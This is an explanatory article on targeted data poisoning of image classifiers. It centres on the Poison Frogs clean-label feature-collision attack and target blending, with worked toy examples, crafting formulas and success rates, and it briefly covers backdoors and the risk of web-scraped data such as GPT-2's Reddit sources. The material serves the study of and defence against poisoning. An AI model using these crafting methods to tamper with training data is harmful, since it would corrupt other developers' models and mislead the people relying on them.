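# Poisoning attacks on deep neural classifiers: Poison Frogs and related methods

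## What does it mean to poison a neural classifier?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning model that changes only its training data. The attacker adds examples or alters some existing ones so that a model trained on the data makes mistakes that suit the attacker. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses "poisoning" more broadly for any attack during the training stage, including tampering with a model's weights or code.

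Most of the work on deep neural networks concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes such as "frog" or "airplane". Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) gave the field its best-known attack name in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. They used slightly altered, correctly labelled pictures of one class to make a network misclassify a chosen picture of another. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) targeted whole groups of similar inputs.

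Attackers can poison training data because of the way developers collect it. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, cite two datasets scraped from the web, Open Images with about 9 million samples and Amazon Products with about 233 million. Both are too large to inspect by hand. An outsider usually cannot edit a dataset that already exists, as Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) noted in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, but can often contribute to one that is still growing. For instance, OpenAI trained its text model GPT-2 on web pages that at least three Reddit users had interacted with, and Jagielski and colleagues point out that a few Reddit accounts could have gotten a page included.

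### How a classifier learns

A neural classifier is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these weights using labelled examples, which here are pictures paired with their correct class. CIFAR-10, a dataset used in many poisoning experiments, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images of 32 by 32 pixels, divided into ten classes.

For every picture, the network outputs a probability for each class, and a loss function turns those probabilities into a penalty. The usual penalty, cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the labelled class. It is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. Training lowers the average penalty by gradient descent, which finds the direction of weight change that would raise the penalty fastest and takes a small step the opposite way.

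θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient, and η for the learning rate, or step size. Each step uses only a small random batch of examples to save computation. One pass through the whole training set is called an epoch.

During training, an example that the network gets badly wrong changes the weights more than one it already gets right. The gradient with respect to the labelled class's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to that class, so the gradient is about ten times as large at p = 0.01 as at p = 0.9. This is partly why a few unusual examples can have an effect well out of proportion to their share of the data.

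A deep network is a chain of layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. By the last layer but one, a picture x has become a list of numbers, its features, written f(x). The space of all such lists is the feature space. The final layer does something simple with them. It gives each class k the score w_k · f(x) + b_k, a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and the network answers with the class that scores highest. Two classes j and k tie where

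(w_j − w_k) · f(x) + (b_j − b_k) = 0,

and this equation describes a flat surface in feature space, the decision boundary between them. In terms of pixels the same boundary is bent in complicated ways. It follows that two pictures with nearly the same features get nearly the same scores, however different they look to a person. The attack in *Poison Frogs* rests on that fact.

### Three ways to train, and too many names for them

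Developers with little data of their own often start from a network that someone else has trained on a large dataset. They can freeze every layer except the last and train only that one (last-layer training), or they can continue training every layer (full fine-tuning). Alternatively, they can start with random weights and train the whole network (training from scratch). The literature has no standard terms for these options, and one of the terms it uses can mislead readers.

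| Setting | Shafahi and colleagues | Schwarzschild and colleagues | Jagielski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer training | transfer learning | frozen feature extractor | last-layer transfer learning |
| Full fine-tuning | end-to-end training | end-to-end fine-tuning | fine-tuning transfer learning |
| Training from scratch | not tested | from-scratch training | end-to-end training |

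"End-to-end training" thus means fine-tuning in *Poison Frogs* and training from scratch in the work on subpopulations. A reader who assumes that *Poison Frogs* also used training from scratch will think it showed much more than it did.

In last-layer training, the function f that maps inputs to feature space is fixed, so a poison (a training example the attacker crafted) stays where the attacker put it in that space, and only the decision boundary can shift in response. Full fine-tuning also changes f, which may move the poison somewhere harmless. If the victim (whoever trains on the poisoned data or the resulting model) trains from scratch, the final f may have little in common with the one the attacker worked with.

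Schwarzschild and colleagues tested the *Poison Frogs* attack with poisons making up 1% of the training images. It succeeded in 22% of attempts against a frozen network whose weights the attacker knew, and in about 1% of attempts against networks trained from scratch. The two tests also differed in training set size and victim architecture, so the training setting does not account for the whole gap, but a success rate is still hard to interpret without knowing the setting.

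### What attackers want

The crudest form of poisoning, called an availability attack, aims to lower a model's overall accuracy until it is useless. According to NIST, developers can usually detect such an attack by monitoring standard performance metrics, which drop sharply.

A targeted attack is harder to notice, because the attacker wants the model to misclassify one chosen test input, the target, and otherwise behave as before. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes "error-specific" attacks, which aim for a particular wrong class, from "error-generic" attacks, which aim for any wrong class. Shafahi and colleagues count only error-specific success, so if the target is an airplane and the attacker wants "frog", an answer of "ship" is a failure.

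A subpopulation attack falls between a targeted attack and an availability attack. It makes the model fail on a group of similar inputs, including ones the attacker has never seen. Jagielski and colleagues define the group with a filter function that marks which inputs belong to it. The attack is targeted if the filter marks a single input, and becomes an availability attack if the filter marks every input.

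In a backdoor attack, the attacker trains the model to misbehave only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger, which may be as simple as a small patch in the corner of a picture. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), which compares backdoors with plain mislabelling, notes that a model with a backdoor can keep strong accuracy on clean data. Ordinary testing may therefore not reveal the backdoor. The attacker must also get the trigger into the input later, and NIST observes that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both the training data and the test data.

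### What attackers know

An attacker usually crafts a poison by running a network and following its gradients, so they need access to one. The assumption most generous to the attacker is that they have the victim's own weights. Shafahi and colleagues assume this, though their attacker does not know the training data. They justify the assumption by pointing out that many developers build on the same few public networks, such as ResNet and Inception. This justification is fair for last-layer training, because the victim then keeps the public weights in every layer but the last.

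An attacker who knows only the victim's architecture can train a surrogate model and hope that poisons crafted on it will also work on the victim. Jagielski and colleagues assume an attacker who has a separate dataset from the same source as the training data, but no access to the training data itself or the victim's weights. The attacker knows the architecture in most of their experiments, and they drop that assumption in one.

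Papers often describe an attacker's knowledge as "white-box" for full knowledge, "black-box" for almost none and "grey-box" for anything in between. These labels are not always applied in the same way. By NIST's definition, a white-box attacker also knows the training data, which would make the attacker in *Poison Frogs* grey-box, whereas Schwarzschild and colleagues list the same attack as white-box.

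### Poisons and adversarial examples

Poisoning changes a neural classifier by altering its training data. In a targeted attack, the input that the model later gets wrong is not modified at all. Poisoning therefore differs from attacks that use adversarial examples, which are pictures altered at test time to make a finished model give a wrong answer. Those alterations are tiny, often invisible to people, and leave the model itself unchanged.

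Some poisoning attacks don't require the attacker to modify the input at test time, so they can work where adversarial examples cannot. Shafahi and colleagues imagine a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's emails. The retailer cannot edit those emails, but can send messages to people inside the organisation whose filter will learn from them. They also describe a face recognition system at a staffed security desk, where people cannot wear odd accessories in front of the camera. Backdoor attacks lack part of this advantage, because the attacker must again modify what the model sees.

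### Why clean labels matter

If the attacker controls the labels, a targeted attack on a flexible model is almost trivial. The attacker puts the target picture into the training set with the wrong label, perhaps several times, and the network memorises it. NIST gives this as the reason researchers mostly study targeted poisoning without label control.

Many real attackers cannot control the labels. A company may pay people to label scraped pictures, and they will label what they see. In malware detection, antivirus programs often supply the labels. Either process would discard a false label supplied by the attacker. A clean-label poison avoids this problem because it has the label an honest human would give it. The attacker starts from an ordinary picture of a frog, called the base image, and changes it so slightly that a reviewer still labels it "frog". The attacker can even leave the picture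 on a website and wait for a scraper to collect it.

Keeping the labels correct makes an attack harder. NIST notes that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than backdoors with false labels. *Checkerboard* (2026), which proposes a clean-label backdoor that needs fewer resources, observes that many effective earlier designs depended on substantial computation and access to data. Some attacks do use false labels, such as the subpopulation attacks of Jagielski and colleagues, which start from deliberately mislabeled examples.

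Nearly every experiment has a poison budget, which is the number of poisons or their share of the training set. For example, 50 poisons in CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are a budget of 0.1%. Shafahi and colleagues cite an earlier targeted attack that needed poisons to make up at least 12.5% of every training batch. The share alone can be misleading. When Schwarzschild and colleagues held it at 1% and varied the size of the dataset, success rates changed without any consistent pattern.

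The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the victim gives the target the label the attacker chose. If 18 of 30 attempts succeed, the rate is 60%, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 30), or about 9 percentage points. *Poison Frogs* used 30 trials per setting in much of its fine-tuning work, so small differences between its success rates mean little.

### Poisoning before deep learning

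According to NIST, the first known poisoning attack took place in 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Virus Bulletin, 2006) describes an earlier test on a spam filter. In 2004, Stern, Mason and Shepherd of Dalhousie University added common English words to the spam in the filter's training and test data. The filter's precision, the share of messages marked as spam that are spam, fell.

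In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, turned this into a deliberate attack on SpamBayes, a popular open-source filter. SpamBayes scores each word by how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail. The attacker sends messages full of ordinary words. When the victim files them as spam, the scores of those words go up, and the filter starts to remove legitimate mail that contains them. With 101 such messages in a training set of 10,000, the filter was no longer worth using. That 1% somewhat understates the size of the attack, because the messages were enormous. With twice as many of them, one version of the attack contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail combined.

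Nelson and colleagues also tried a focused version, using only words the attacker expected in one particular email. With 300 attack messages, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words changed how the filter classified 60% of the 20 target emails. The attack messages were spam and the victim labelled them correctly, so this was targeted, clean-label poisoning ten years before *Poison Frogs*.

Biggio and colleagues calculated the poison instead of guessing words. They attacked a support vector machine, a learner simpler than a neural network that separates two classes with as wide a margin as it can. The attacker copies a training example, flips its label, and then repeatedly shifts it in whichever direction most increases the loss on a separate set of examples, retraining the machine after each shift. They tested this on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 against 1, with 100 training images.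 A single poisoned image raised the error from between 2% and 5% to between 15% and 20%, far more than flipping the label alone did. The shifts also made the poisoned 7 look more like a 1.

The method requires calculating how the trained model would change if the poison changed slightly. For a support vector machine, this can be derived from the mathematics of its optimal solution. Deep networks rarely reach an exact optimum, and the standard calculation takes time that grows with the cube of the number of weights. Muñoz-González and colleagues avoided these problems with back-gradient optimisation, which traces the steps of training backwards, and in 2017 they used it to attack a convolutional network, the standard design for images, with more than 450,000 weights. Ten poisons among 1,000 images of digits barely changed the network's error, whereas ten crafted against logistic regression,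 a linear classifier, raised that model's error from 2% to 4.3%.

The belief, around 2017, that deep networks resist poisoning better than simpler learners rested on thin evidence. Muñoz-González and colleagues called their experiments preliminary and ran only one small test on a convolutional network, using three digits. In the same paper, a small neural network did a little better than linear models on spam (an error of up to 25% against 30%, with 15% of the data poisoned) and no better on ransomware.

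Another limitation of the digit test was that it measured error over all test images, and a targeted attacker doesn't need to raise that error. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* that deep networks have enough capacity to memorise poisoned samples without getting noticeably worse on ordinary ones. If that is right, the same capacity that kept the error flat in 2017 would help an attacker who wanted the network to misread only one image.

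## How can one correctly labelled image change the answer on another?

A network that can memorise single training examples can also memorise one made by an attacker. Shafahi and colleagues first exploited this in networks where only the last layer is trained. Suppose the victim is training a classifier to tell dogs from fish, and the attacker wants it to label a particular photograph of a fish, the target, as "dog".

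The attacker takes a photograph of a dog as the base image and alters it slightly until the frozen layers give it almost the same features as the target fish. This is called a feature collision. The altered image is still labelled "dog", so to classify it correctly, the last layer must output "dog" for features almost identical to the target's.

### The objective

Write t for the target, b for the base image and f for the frozen layers, which turn a picture into its features. The poison p is the picture x that makes this sum as small as possible:

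‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The first term is the squared distance between the picture's features and the target's, and the second, weighted by β, is the squared distance between its pixels and those of the base image. If β is small, the features match closely but the dog may look damaged. If β is large, the picture looks like a perfect dog but also has a dog's features, so it is useless as a poison. Shafahi and colleagues tuned β until the poisons looked realistic.

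The second term discourages visible changes but doesn't rule them out. When Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced the attack on small CIFAR-10 pictures, some of the poisons were obviously distorted, including a cat that was no longer recognisable. The attacker can instead drop the second term and set a limit on how much any pixel may change, called a perturbation bound and usually written ε (epsilon). After each step, the attacker reduces any change that exceeds ε to that limit.

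Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) had already shown, in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, that such a picture usually exists. They paired photographs at random and altered one of each pair so that its features resembled the other's, changing no pixel by more than 10 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. In 95 of 100 pairs the network gave the altered picture the other picture's class, and in the remaining five it gave neither picture's class. By several statistical measures, the altered pictures' features were also much like those of natural images nearby in feature space. Sabour and colleagues made their pictures to fool a network that was already trained, whereas *Poison Frogs* puts the same kind of picture into the training set.

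### Crafting the poison

The attacker starts from the base image and repeats two steps. In both, the network's weights stay fixed and only the pixels change.

Step 1: x̂ = x − λ∇‖f(x) − f(t)‖²

Step 2: x_new = (x̂ + λβb) / (1 + λβ)

Step 1 is gradient descent on the pixels, with step size λ, and brings the image's features closer to the target's. Step 2 takes a weighted average of the result and the base image. If λβ is 0.01, for example, this step moves every pixel about 1% of the way back to its original value.

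This procedure is a standard one called forward-backward splitting. Goldstein, Studer and Baraniuk (2014), in *A Field Guide to Forward-Backward Splitting with a FASTA Implementation*, explain why it settles where it should. At a minimum of the objective the two steps cancel exactly, so the picture stops changing. (With the formulas above, the two steps cancel at a minimum of the objective with β/2 in place of β. This hardly matters when the attacker tunes β by eye.)

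Their guarantee holds for sufficiently small steps and convex objectives, which have no false minima to get stuck in. The feature distance in a deep network is not convex, so the attacker has no guarantee and checks how close the features have come. Shafahi and colleagues stopped after 1,000 rounds, or earlier if the poison's features came within 3 units of the target's. They chose 3 because it was the smallest distance between any two of their training images.

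### A toy example

Imagine pictures with only two pixels, x1 and x2, and a network that computes a single feature:

f(x) = 0.1 x1 + 10 x2

| Picture | Pixels (x1, x2) | Feature | Distance from base image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base image | (10, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Target | (−10, 0) | −1 | 20 |
| Poison | (10, −0.2) | −1 | 0.2 |

The base image and the target differ only in x1, which is the difference a person would notice. The attacker leaves x1 unchanged and makes a tiny change to x2. Because the feature is a hundred times as sensitive to x2 as to x1, this change gives the poison exactly the target's feature, yet the poison is a hundred times closer to the base image than the target is.

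The algorithm finds this solution by itself. The gradient at the base image is (0.4, 40). With λ = 0.001 and β = 0.25, the first step changes x1 by −0.0004 and x2 by −0.04, and the feature drops from 1 to about 0.6. The pull back towards the base image is negligible at this setting. Each further round removes about a fifth of the remaining gap, and after 20 rounds the poison's feature is within 0.03 of the target's. With a larger step size of λ = 0.02, each step would overshoot so far that the gap would roughly triple every round.

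Raising β to 100 in the objective shifts the best compromise to about (10, −0.1). This point is half as far from the base image as before, but its feature is about 0, midway between those of the base image and the target.

Real networks have a similar mismatch between pixels and features. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) measured it in an earlier attack of a different design, which succeeded on 57% of targets in the same dog-against-fish task. The attack changed the pixels by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class. In feature space, the same changes were about as large as the corresponding average distance.

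### What the last layer does with the poison

With two classes, the last layer needs only one list of weights, w, and a constant, c. It answers "dog" when the score w · f(x) + c is positive. A layer trained on clean data would call the poison a fish, since its features are those of a fish. The probability q that it gives to the poison's actual label, "dog", is therefore close to zero, and the poison has a large gradient. One step of plain gradient descent on the poison changes the weights to

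w_new = w + η(1 − q) f(p)

where η is the learning rate. This raises the target's score by η(1 − q) f(p) · f(t). Because f(p) and f(t) are nearly equal, the poison's own score goes up by almost the same amount. Training cannot make the poison more of a dog without doing the same to the target, and the target is not in the training set to push back. The clean fish do push back, but only while the layer still has something to learn from them.

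The attack works if, after training, the poison is closer to the target in feature space than to the decision boundary (a distance called the poison's margin). The boundary then cannot pass between them, so the target must also be classified as a "dog", as Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) note in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*. A loose collision can therefore succeed if the poison ends up deep in the dog region, while a tight one can fail if the layer never learns to classify the poison as a dog.

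With two features, the boundary can move to put one fish on the dog side without putting many others there. This is impossible with the toy example's single feature, because the boundary is a threshold that can only slide. Suppose the ordinary dogs are at (1, 0), the ordinary fish are at (−1, 0), and c is zero. Assume also that the target photograph is unusual in some way that affects the second feature, so that the target and the poison are both at (−1, 3).

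| Weights | Ordinary dogs | Ordinary fish | Poison and target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before poisoning: (1, 0) | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| After poisoning: (1, 0.5) | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

The boundary has rotated by about 27 degrees, and the poison and the target have changed sides. Ordinary pictures have all stayed on the same side because they do not differ in the direction the rotation used. Koh and Liang explained their own attack in the same way, saying that it moved a training image in a direction of low variance and the model overfitted in that direction. They expected attacks to get harder as the training set grows, presumably because more data leaves fewer such directions unconstrained.

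*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single training point can plant a backdoor in a linear classifier, even if the attacker has seen none of the other data. If the ordinary data do not vary in the poison's direction, the poisoned classifier gives the same answers on them as a clean one. This attacker has an easier task than one using feature collision, because they can modify the test input and make the poison as large as necessary. In the theorem, the required size grows with the number of training examples. A feature-collision poison can't be made arbitrarily large, because its features have to match the target's.

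### One poison among 1,801 images

Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack on InceptionV3, a public image network that gives each picture 2,048 features. The training set contained 900 photographs of dogs and 900 of fish from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, plus one poison image. They first removed all test pictures that were also in the training set, because an attacker could otherwise have used the same picture as both base image and target.

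This left 1,099 test pictures, 698 of dogs and 401 of fish. Each served as the target once, with its own poison and a newly trained last layer. All 1,099 attacks succeeded. The clean network was 99.5% accurate, so it probably misclassified five or six of the targets before any poisoning, too few to matter. The poisoned networks gave the wrong class a median probability of 99.6%.

Accuracy on the test set fell by 0.2 percentage points on average and by 0.4 at worst. The test set has 1,099 pictures, so a drop of 0.2 points means about two more misclassified pictures, one of which may be the target.

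The poisons were also hard to spot by eye. Shafahi and colleagues show several made from the same dog image, each aimed at a different fish, that look identical to one another and to the original. They report that any base image could be used, although higher-resolution images needed fewer rounds. The success rate stayed at 100% when they replaced the pixel penalty with a limit of 2 out of 255 on the change to any pixel value.

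To check this explanation, Poison Frogs measured the angle between the last layer's weights after clean training and after poisoned training. The angle averaged 23 degrees, a large change for one picture in 1,801. Most of the rotation happened in the first of 100 epochs, so the attack might survive a shorter or less careful training run. The rotated boundary still classified nearly every other picture correctly, so it must have turned mostly in directions that matter little to those pictures, as in the example with two features.

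The 23-degree angle is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the last layer started from random weights. If many settings of the weights fit the data, two clean runs may also end at an angle to each other. Shafahi and colleagues do not report the angle between clean runs, so it is unclear how much of the 23 degrees the poison caused.

Poison Frogs then added 900 pictures of cats as a third class. Attacks on 100 randomly chosen targets, again with one poison each, all succeeded. Accuracy on clean test pictures was 96.4%.

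### Why 100% is not the general rule

Shafahi and colleagues warn that attacks on last-layer training will not generally succeed every time. They attribute their result to the last layer having more weights to adjust (2,048) than examples to fit (1,801). Fitting an example means solving one equation in the weights. With more unknowns than equations, there are normally many exact solutions, so the layer can fit every training image at once, however unusual one of them is. Shafahi and colleagues say this is certain as long as no image appears twice. It also requires that no image's features are a weighted sum of the others', but this is a mild condition for real photographs.

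Poison Frogs extends the argument to more classes by multiplying the number of features by the number of classes. Three classes have 3 × 2,048 = 6,144 weights, far more than the 2,700 clean images, and the paper suggests that extra classes may even help the attacker. This seems too generous, because each image now has three scores instead of one, so the number of equations grows along with the number of weights. For arbitrary labels, 2,048 features guarantee a perfect fit only up to about 2,048 images, whatever the number of classes, and the three-class task had more. The result still holds because the layer did fit the data in practice. The training loss was close to zero, and the layer classified every training image correctly, including the poison. Dogs, fish and cats are easy to separate with these features, and the poison was the only example that was hard to fit.

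Later results on CIFAR-10 are much weaker. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, ran the feature-collision attack against a frozen ResNet-18 with 2,500 training images and a poison budget of 1%. They suspected that success depends heavily on the target, so they trained 100 clean networks and recorded how consistently the networks classified each test image correctly during training. They kept only targets that all 100 networks classified correctly at the end. The attack succeeded on 28.4% of the targets with the least consistent record and 1.2% of those with the most consistent record. In the most consistent group, it raised the probability of the attacker's class by an average of only 4 percentage points.

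Counting weights would not have predicted this result. ResNet-18 gives 512 features, so a last layer for ten classes has 5,120 weights, about twice the number of training images, which by the multiplication argument is plenty to fit the poisons. But there were nearly five times as many images as features, so a perfect fit was not guaranteed. Other differences between the experiments could also matter. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, which leaves fewer pixels to adjust and may make a close collision harder to achieve. Xu and colleagues also trained for 40 epochs instead of 100. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so the 100% success rate is best read as what one poison can do when the last layer can fit everything and the collision is close.

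### The attacker has to know the frozen layers

Step 1 of the algorithm needs the gradient of f with respect to the pixels, so the attacker must have a copy of the victim's frozen network, often called the feature extractor. If they guess the wrong network, the poison and target may not be close together in the victim's feature space. Zhu and colleagues point out that each extractor has its own feature space, and two pictures that nearly coincide in one can be far apart in another. Sabour and colleagues saw an early sign of this when they tested their altered pictures on other networks, which misclassified 54% of them on average, but usually not as the class each picture was made to imitate. Such errors don't help a poisoning attack. Unless the poison's features are close to the target's, the last layer can learn to classify the poison as a dog without changing how it classifies the target.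 In the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, the success rate fell from 22% against a known extractor to 7% against unknown ones.

Knowing the feature extractor is also not enough for the attacker if the victim then changes it during training. When Shafahi and colleagues trained every layer, a single poison image no longer worked.

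## Why is the attack harder when the whole network is retrained?

When Shafahi and colleagues retrained the whole network with a single poison example, training changed the poison's features instead of the network's decision boundary, and the network still assigned the target to its own class.

Poison Frogs tested the attack on a scaled-down AlexNet, an early image classifier, with two convolutional layers. After 200 epochs of training on clean CIFAR-10 images, the network correctly classified every training image and 74.5% of the test images. The attack used an airplane as the target and a frog as the base image. One poison image was crafted using the network's own weights and added to the training set, and every layer was then trained for ten more epochs.

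Poison Frogs projected the network's nearly 200 features onto a plane with one axis running from the average airplane to the average frog. Before retraining, the poison overlapped the target among the airplanes. Afterwards the poison was back among the frogs, while the target stayed with the airplanes. The final layer's boundary had barely moved. Even in later experiments with 50 poisons, it turned by only a fraction of a degree, compared with 23 degrees when only the last layer was trained.

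Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to a flaw in the early layers, which react strongly to pixel changes that mean nothing to a person. The attacker needs that flaw to create the collision, but a picture that exploits it and is labeled "frog" is also the ideal training example for removing it. In adversarial training, defenders do this deliberately, adding correctly labeled adversarial examples to the training set to make a network more robust.

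The toy network from the last section shows the repair. Its single feature was 0.1 x1 + 10 x2, and the poison exploited the large weight on x2. Suppose that training cuts this weight from 10 to 0. The poison's feature returns to 1, the same as the base image's, and the collision is gone. The repair costs nothing on the clean pictures, because x2 is zero in all of them. The boundary can stay at zero throughout. (Other repairs would also work. Raising the weight on x1 from 0.1 to 0.3 gives the poison a feature of 1 and the target a feature of −3.)

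### Is full fine-tuning really what made the difference?

One reviewer for NIPS 2018, which accepted the paper, was sceptical of the comparison with last-layer training because the network and dataset had changed too, and asked for both kinds of training on CIFAR-10. The angles are also hard to compare because the final layer started from random weights in the last-layer experiment but from trained weights when the whole network was retrained. The whole-network experiment also used a tenth as many epochs and a learning rate about 540 times smaller. With these settings, one would expect the final layer to turn less whether or not the other layers could change.

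The movement of the poison back to the frogs is better evidence, since it doesn't depend on comparing the two experiments. A later paper by Zhu and colleagues, *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, also supports the main claim. It tested both kinds of training on CIFAR-10 with several larger networks, using poisons that surrounded the target in feature space instead of colliding with it. The poisons succeeded in about half of attempts or more on most networks when only the last layer was trained, but those crafted on the last layer's features almost never worked with full fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a whole network generalises well enough to tell the poisons from the target, which a linear layer on fixed features cannot do.

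Not every kind of poisoning is harder when the whole network is retrained. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) studied attacks that aim to ruin overall accuracy. One such attack lowered a network's accuracy by 26 percentage points when every layer could train, but by only about 8 points when the feature extractor was frozen. An attacker with that aim doesn't have to keep the poisons close to a particular image.

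### Blending the target into the poisons

A targeted attacker therefore needs a resemblance between poison and target that training can't easily remove. The solution in *Poison Frogs* is to put a faint copy of the target into each base image before crafting the poison, which the paper calls watermarking. With an opacity of γ, the new base image is

b_new = γt + (1 − γ)b

so at γ = 0.3 every pixel is 30% target and 70% base image. The attacker then runs the usual feature-collision procedure from this blended picture.

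In the toy example, blending 30% of the target (−10, 0) with 70% of the base image (10, 0) gives (4, 0). The attacker then changes x2 from 0 to −0.14 to make the blended image collide with the target.

| Picture | Pixels (x1, x2) | Feature before repair | Feature after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base image | (10, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Target | (−10, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| Plain poison | (10, −0.2) | −1 | 1 |
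| Blended poison | (4, −0.14) | −1 | 0.4 |

After the repair, the plain poison is indistinguishable from an ordinary base image, but the blended poison is still 30% of the way towards the target. The attack hasn't succeeded yet, because the target's feature is still −1. Further training on the poison has to raise that feature as well.

The individual details of real pictures make that possible. Give the toy pictures a third pixel, x3, which is 0 in ordinary pictures and 20 in the target. The network's weight on x3 is initially 0. The blended poison now has x3 = 6, while every clean training picture has x3 = 0. Starting from the repaired network, one gradient step on the poison adds a small multiple of the poison's pixel values to the weights. If the multiple is 0.02, the weight on x1 rises from 0.1 to 0.18 and the weight on x3 rises from 0 to 0.12. The weight on x2 stays close to zero.

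| Picture | Pixels (x1, x2, x3) | Feature before the step | Feature after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary base-class picture | (10, 0, 0) | 1 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary target-class picture | (−10, 0, 0) | −1 | −1.8 |
| Blended poison | (4, −0.14, 6) | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Target | (−10, 0, 20) | −1 | 0.6 |

The target has crossed to the base class's side of the boundary, which has not moved, and the ordinary pictures are now further from it. Shafahi and colleagues saw the same pattern in the real network when they used 50 blended poisons. During training, the target moved with the poisons from the airplanes to the frogs, while the final layer barely changed. The attack therefore works differently than it does when only the last layer is trained.

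### Why the poisons need different base images

With a single blended poison, the network can easily learn whatever distinguishes that image from the target. With many poisons made from different base images, it has to separate all of them from the target at once. Shafahi and colleagues argue that a network of moderate size cannot do this, because apart from their label, the poisons have only the target in common.

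The argument can be made more exact for a network like the toy one, whose feature is a weighted sum of pixels. One training step on a poison p changes the target's feature in proportion to p · t, the sum of the products of their pixels. Leaving out the small changes made by the collision procedure, this is

p · t = γ(t · t) + (1 − γ)(b · t)

The first term is positive for every poison, but the second depends on the base image. If pixel values are measured from their average, the second term will be positive for some base images and negative for others, so much of it cancels over 50 varied base images, while the first term adds up over all 50 poisons. If all 50 poisons are made from a single base image, the second term never cancels, and if it is negative, it works against the attacker for every poison.

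The clean training images also do little to counteract the poisons at first, because the network already classifies them all correctly and probably only the poisons produce large gradients.

### How often the attack succeeded

Shafahi and colleagues varied the number of poisons from 1 to 70 and ran 30 trials for each number. Each trial used a random target, and each poison had its own random base image. The success rate rose steadily with the number of poisons. With 50 poisons at 30% opacity, about 60% of attacks made the network classify a bird as a dog. Lowering the opacity to 20% reduced the success rate.

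Poison Frogs also tested a second pair of classes, with airplanes as targets and frogs as base images, to check that the result did not depend on the classes. The attack succeeded on 53% of randomly chosen airplanes, which is compatible with the 60% for birds given so few trials.

Poison Frogs tests which parts of the method matter by leaving out one at a time while attacking a particular airplane image with 50 poisons. The full method worked, with most of the change happening in the first epoch. The attack failed when all the poisons came from one base image, when they had the target blended in but were made without the feature-collision step, and when they were made without the blending. The paper concludes that all three parts are necessary.

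That is a strong conclusion to draw from one airplane, especially one that the network gave only about a 70% probability of being an airplane before the attack. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) provides independent support. It recreated the fine-tuning setting and confirmed that feature collision fails there without blending. Its own method reached 100% success with about 25 unblended poisons, so not every fine-tuning attack needs blending. The sceptical reviewer for NIPS also pointed to an earlier attack by Suciu and colleagues that had worked on convolutional networks without blending, though poisons made up a far larger share of every training batch.

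### Choosing an easy target

An attacker who doesn't mind which picture the network gets wrong can pick a vulnerable one. Shafahi and colleagues reasoned that an outlier, a picture unlike most others in its class, should be easier to get misclassified because it has few training examples near it to keep its classification from changing. A picture close to the decision boundary also has to move less to cross it. They used 50 poison frogs against each of the 50 airplanes that the network classified correctly but with the lowest confidence. The attack succeeded on 70% of them, 17 percentage points more than on random airplanes.

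The difference between the 70% and 53% success rates could be due to chance. The first is 35 successes out of 50, and the second is presumably 16 out of 30. If the two kinds of target were equally easy to attack, a gap at least this large would still occur about one time in seven.

Xu and colleagues provide better evidence that some targets are easier to attack than others. They ran 72,000 attacks of a different kind on networks trained from scratch. Among airplane images, the attack succeeded 94% of the time on those that clean networks had classified least consistently during training, and 47% of the time on those classified most consistently.

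Confidence at the end of training did not reliably predict how easy an airplane was to attack. Xu and colleagues compared two groups of airplanes that clean networks had classified with average final confidence above 99%. The attack succeeded on 47% of attempts in one group and 91% in the other, which had slightly higher confidence. Because both groups were at the top of the scale, this does not show that low-confidence airplanes are a bad choice. But a picture that a network classifies with near certainty can still be an easy target if the network was inconsistent about it earlier in training.

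### A visible blend and a weak network

Blending makes the poisons harder to hide. It changes each pixel by 30% of the difference between the two pictures, so where the bird is 100 brightness levels lighter than the dog, the pixel changes by 30 levels. In the last-layer experiment, changes of at most 2 levels per pixel were enough for a 100% success rate.

Shafahi and colleagues say that a 30% blend is often hard to recognise in CIFAR-10 pictures, although a 50% blend is noticeable. They admit that the frogs blended with airplanes do not always look clean, while the dogs blended with birds look better. Their main defence is that a labeller does not know the target and is unlikely to see all the poisons side by side. This is reasonable for someone who only has to choose between "dog" and "bird", but less so for someone looking for tampering, who could notice the same faint bird in 50 different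 pictures of dogs. For larger photographs they suggest making the target look like part of the scene, for instance by adding the airplane to the sky behind a frog, but they did not test this.

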